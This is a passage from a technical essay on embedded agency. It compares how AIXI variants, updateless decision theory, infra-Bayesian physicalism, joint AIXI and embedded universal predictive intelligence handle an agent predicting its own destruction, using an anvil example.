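AIXI only needs to predict that its reward will stop when it dies, so it doesn't matter whether its picture of the world after that is accurate. Accuracy would matter for a robot that wanted to keep a lighthouse lit or save a ship's crew. Bensinger argued that a Solomonoff inductor will have inaccurate beliefs about worlds in which it doesn't exist, because it is designed only to predict what it senses.

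The halting programs that Bensinger had in mind and Cyan's programs, which go on modelling the universe, differ in what they imply about a world without the agent. A surviving robot could never learn from its percepts which kind was right. But a program that already models the sea will keep the waves moving after a camera breaks unless an extra instruction stops them. Cyan's kind of program therefore seems likely to be shorter, provided that the robot's record favours programs that model the sea at all.

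Bensinger mentions a variant of AIXI by Alex Mennen that has preferences about patterns in the world it models. Suppose a robot running this variant can save a ship's crew by jumping to its death, which it values at 100 if the world continues, or stay on the cliff, which it values at 60. If it gives a 50% probability to programs that halt when it dies, jumping is worth 50 and it stays. If it gives them 10%, jumping is worth 90 and it jumps.

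Mennen's robot is still a Cartesian agent, since its actions come from outside the world it models. It can sacrifice itself for good reasons without representing its own thinking as part of that world. But its designer would have to define what counts as saving the crew in a way that works for any program that might turn out to be the correct model of the world, which seems very difficult.

### Bridge hypotheses

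Bensinger wanted to replace Solomonoff induction with what he called naturalised induction. The agent would consider physical universes together with bridge hypotheses, which link physical states to its experiences and computations. One bridge hypothesis might be that the agent sees red whenever certain memory cells hold certain values. The agent would initially give more weight to simpler universes and simpler bridges, then adjust the weights in light of evidence.

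AIXI's hypotheses already contain read-out rules, which select the bits that become percepts. Bensinger objects that AIXI always relates its experience to the world in the same way, by equating what it senses with what the program prints. A bridge hypothesis also specifies where the agent's own computation takes place, so it implies that the agent will stop seeing and choosing if the anvil crushes the cells where that computation happens.

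This gives the right answer about the anvil only if the robot believes the right bridge. Another bridge might locate the robot's experiences in its memory cells while they work and somewhere over the beach once they break. Both bridges fit everything the robot has experienced so far, so it would need a prior that made the second much less probable. Bensinger presented naturalised induction as an open problem and did not supply such a prior. The dispute about the length of read-out rules would therefore recur as one about the length of bridges.

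### Wei Dai's updateless agent

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), thought that UDT might already have solved Bensinger's problem. He started from the idea that logical facts have physical consequences. For example, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2 (Fermat's Last Theorem), so no physical computer that searches for such numbers will ever find any.

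An agent's decision is also a logical fact about what a certain algorithm outputs for a certain input. A UDT agent has preferences about how whole universes turn out. It supposes that its algorithm outputs X on input Y, works out what would follow in each universe that might contain the algorithm, and chooses the output with the best consequences. Wei Dai didn't think such an agent needed anything special to connect its experiences to physics.

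Another participant in the discussion explained how this would deal with the anvil. The agent looks for everything in a modelled universe that depends on its output. If it outputs "drop the anvil", much less of what happens later will depend on its algorithm. Unless its preferences are very strange, it will rate this outcome poorly. By the same reasoning, it would recognize why building a faster copy of itself is useful, which is hard for AIXI.

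Yudkowsky replied that UDT might help with one part of the problem. In the version he wrote down, the agent chooses a map from sequences of sensory inputs to actions, so someone must already have decided what counts as an input. If the robot gets a new sensor, the map has to change. Yudkowsky preferred an agent that could treat any event in its computer's memory as an observation. He also listed questions that UDT leaves open, including what prior to put on universes, how to find computations equivalent to the agent's own in a model of physics, and how an agent made of parts should modify itself.

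Wei Dai answered that a preprocessor could put all the sensory data into a fixed format. He also thought that a problem counts as solved if it has been reduced to another problem that researchers must solve anyway. Yudkowsky did not use the word "solved" in that way.

The argument about sensors makes little difference to the anvil problem, because a crushed computer produces no output, whatever format its inputs had. However, the UDT agent must still recognise that the computer under the anvil runs its algorithm, which is one of the problems on Yudkowsky's list. UDT explains well why an agent would avoid the anvil once it had recognised its own computer, but it doesn't explain how the agent recognises that computer.

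### Agents that their world computes

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes the boundary between agent and environment in two stages. First, the agent shares its storage with the environment, which can then read and change the agent's code. Second, the environment does all of the agent's computation. At each step it produces the next version of the agent, π_(t+1), with a probability ρ(π_(t+1) | π_1 … π_t) that depends on the earlier versions.

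*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), by Bill Hibbard, describes how Orseau and Ring judge an agent. A utility function scores the sequence of the agent's versions so far, and the value of the current version is the expected, discounted sum of future scores. The best agent is the starting program with the highest value among those within a maximum length. Orseau and Ring limit the length because the best program might otherwise be infinitely long.

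Death needs no special treatment here. If an anvil lands on the robot, its next version is a heap of broken parts that does nothing. If the utility function scores such heaps low, the best starting program will avoid anvils, provided that some program within the length limit can do so.

But this tells us what a designer who knew ρ would build, and Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". Hibbard objects that the framework gives no way to infer ρ from observations. In this respect it resembles AIμ, which is given the true environment from the start. The framework can express that an anvil destroys the robot, but it doesn't explain how the robot would find this out. Wyeth and Hutter also doubt that the framework is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

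*New paper* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announces work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on agents that treat their future versions as ordinary parts of the world. In a model based on formal logic, they found that a naive approach can allow such an agent to put off an important task forever. For example, a robot might see water rising and reason that it need not move yet because its next version will. If each version trusts the next in this way, the robot drowns, even though it knows that it is part of the world and that water would destroy it.

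In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel try to formalize the link between physics and computation. Each hypothesis covers both the results of computations and the state of the physical world. An operation called the bridge transform then determines which computations the physical world runs, so the agent can locate itself in the universe. Once the anvil lands on the agent's chip, the universe no longer runs the agent's computation there.

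Vanessa Kosoy has explained why ordinary probabilities aren't enough for this. If an agent is certain that 2 + 2 is 4, then every possible universe is consistent with having computed it, and under the bridge transform nearly all programs would count as always running. A single probability distribution doesn't capture the uncertainty the agent needs about the results of computations, so Kosoy and Appel use sets of distributions, somewhat like the credal sets in Wyeth and Hutter's ignorance reading.

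In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy traces the strongest objection to its "monotonicity principle". Roughly, the agent can never prefer that the universe run fewer computations. This conflicts with human preferences, since most people would rather that a mind in agony did not exist. It would also seem to prevent the agent from wanting its own computation to stop as an end in itself. AIXI has no such restriction and prefers death if all its rewards are negative.

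### Predicting actions as well as percepts

Work published in 2025 stays closer to AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter call one approach, the version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle, excellent and perhaps underappreciated. The oracle answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a certain output, even if the program consults the same oracle. This agent's hypotheses can therefore include worlds that contain agents exactly like it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still counts the agent as separate from its environment, because its own actions enter the model from outside. So putting a perfect copy of the agent in the model doesn't by itself make the agent part of the world.

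Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI takes a more direct route. It applies Solomonoff induction to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 and so on. Each hypothesis has to predict what the robot will do as well as what it will perceive. To plan, joint AIXI then extracts the probabilities of the percepts:

ξ^U(e_1 … e_t | a_1 … a_t) = Π ξ_U(e_i | a_1 e_1 … a_i).

Here ξ_U is the Solomonoff mixture over the whole sequence, and the product runs over every step up to t. Joint AIXI chooses the actions with the highest expected reward according to ξ^U.

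In ordinary AIXI, staying on the cliff can't change the odds between two hypotheses that differ only about the jump. In joint AIXI it can, because a hypothesis gains weight if it predicted that the robot would stay. As an invented example, suppose that joint AIXI starts with two equally probable hypotheses:

- The fall is fatal, and the robot avoids fatal acts, so it stays 99% of the time.
- The fall is harmless, and the robot stays or jumps at random.

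Each time the robot stays, the odds of the fatal hypothesis rise by a factor of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. After ten steps they are about 926 to 1, even though the robot has never jumped.

Unfortunately, joint AIXI applies the same reasoning to the jump. It judges a jump by what it would expect to perceive given that it had jumped. The fatal hypothesis gave jumping a probability of 1% and the harmless one gave it 50%, so at the first step, the odds given a jump would be 50 to 1 that the fall is harmless. In effect, the robot reasons that it probably wouldn't be jumping if the fall were fatal. After ten steps of staying, the odds even given a jump are about 19 to 1 that the fall is fatal, so by then the robot should be more cautious.

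This is a form of evidential decision theory, which judges an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. Causal decision theory would keep the odds fixed and consider only what the jump would cause. The example also depends on which explanations of the robot's behaviour are short. If, under a third hypothesis, the fall were harmless and the robot stayed out of habit 99% of the time, staying would never change the odds between that hypothesis and the fatal one.

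### What Wyeth and Hutter prove

Wyeth and Hutter's main negative result concerns a simple environment with no observations, in which the reward always equals the action, 0 or 1. They prove that for some sequence of actions, the total probability that joint AIXI's predictor assigns to the correct rewards falls towards zero. This can't happen with ordinary AIXI's predictor. If the program that copies the action is 10 bits long, the total probability it assigns to the correct rewards never falls below 1/1,024.

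The sequence of actions in this result can't be computable. Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary choose it because joint AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than its hypotheses. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself.

They also prove that normalising the predictor lets it learn any deterministic environment in AIXI's class, even if an adversary chooses the actions. In the copying environment, the normalised probability of the correct reward tends to 1.

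Together, these results imply that without normalisation the probability of the incorrect reward tends to zero, since otherwise normalising wouldn't help. The rest of the missing probability therefore goes to neither reward, which makes it semimeasure loss. If we interpret this loss as the probability of death, joint AIXI's predictor repeatedly assigns substantial probability to the sequence being about to end, although it never ends. Ordinary AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying tends to zero in this environment, whatever it does.

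Normalisation removes this false alarm by removing every prediction that percepts will end, so the agent could then expect death only in the form of blank percepts. The positive result also covers only environments that supply percepts forever, so it guarantees nothing about an action that would end them.

### An action that never comes

The definition of joint AIXI has another consequence for the anvil example, though Wyeth and Hutter don't discuss it. Suppose the anvil crushes the computer but misses the camera, which delivers one more image. After that image, the sequence ends where the robot's next action should be.

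Suppose also that joint AIXI is 99% confident that this will happen. It values its later rewards using the probability of the next percept given the next action. But the hypotheses in which the computer is crushed don't produce a next action, so they drop out of this calculation, and the 1% in which it survives get all the weight. If surviving would bring 0.5 per step for a thousand steps, joint AIXI values the future after the anvil at about 500, when the correct value is about 5. It would drop the anvil for a slightly better reward afterwards.

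A fall that wrecks the whole robot before another percept arrives is different, because the sequence ends where a percept should be. Joint AIXI counts this loss in the same way as ordinary AIXI. So an agent that models its own actions as part of the world could be careful about cliffs and still fail to avoid an anvil that would destroy it. Critics of AIXI objected that its formula assumes there will always be a next choice, and joint AIXI assumes this too when it plans.

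One remedy is to plan only the next action and let the model predict the later ones. An agent called Self-AIXI does this by predicting its own policy from its past behaviour and picking the action that is best if it then follows that policy. Wyeth and Hutter mention that joint AIXI could use the same strategy. If joint AIXI also counted a missing action as the end of all reward, it would value the anvil at about 5. V_V's programs have much the same structure, with one free action followed by whatever the modelled machine would do.

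Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from its beliefs about the environment. It could see an anvil crush the chip that produces its actions without changing its prediction of its next action. For the remedy to work well, a single hypothesis has to cover both the chip and those actions.

### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by a team mostly at Google, uses hypotheses of this kind, which it calls universes. Each universe assigns probabilities to the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent keeps a weighted mixture of universes and updates it after every action and percept.

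The paper's central condition is a "grain of truth", meaning that the mixture gives positive weight to the true universe, with the agent in it. If this holds, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities. Joint AIXI doesn't meet the condition, because its own behaviour is too hard for its hypotheses to compute. The paper therefore constructs a new predictor, the reflective universal inductor, and proves that it exists. This predictor can reason about universes containing agents that use the same predictor.

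The paper is mainly about cooperation. In its Twin Prisoner's Dilemma example, two identical agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. An agent that treats its choice as separate from the world defects, because defecting gives it a better outcome whatever the other does. An embedded agent expects its twin to choose as it does, so it cooperates, and both do better than if they had defected.

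This kind of reasoning lets the agent count itself as one of a class of similar agents, an ability that Rob said AIXI lacked. The paper proves that with a Solomonoff prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, because universes that contain similar agents have shorter descriptions. If a robot's twin stops acting when an anvil hits it, a universe with a short description might apply the same rule to the robot. The robot could then expect its own actions to stop after such a blow, without the jacks that matheist's AIXItls needed.

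Like the earlier guarantees, the convergence theorem doesn't ensure that a robot that never jumps will correctly predict what would happen if it did. The paper also shows that its agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs. A robot that stays on a cliff because it wrongly believes the fall would harm it could remain in such an equilibrium forever.

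The paper's best-response rule also replaces the agent's predictions of its own actions with the policy being considered, as joint AIXI does. If a universe can end just before the agent's next action, it seems the agent could make the same mistake about the anvil unless the planner treats missing actions separately. The agent's model could then predict quite accurately that the anvil will stop its computer, but the agent would ignore that prediction when deciding what to do.
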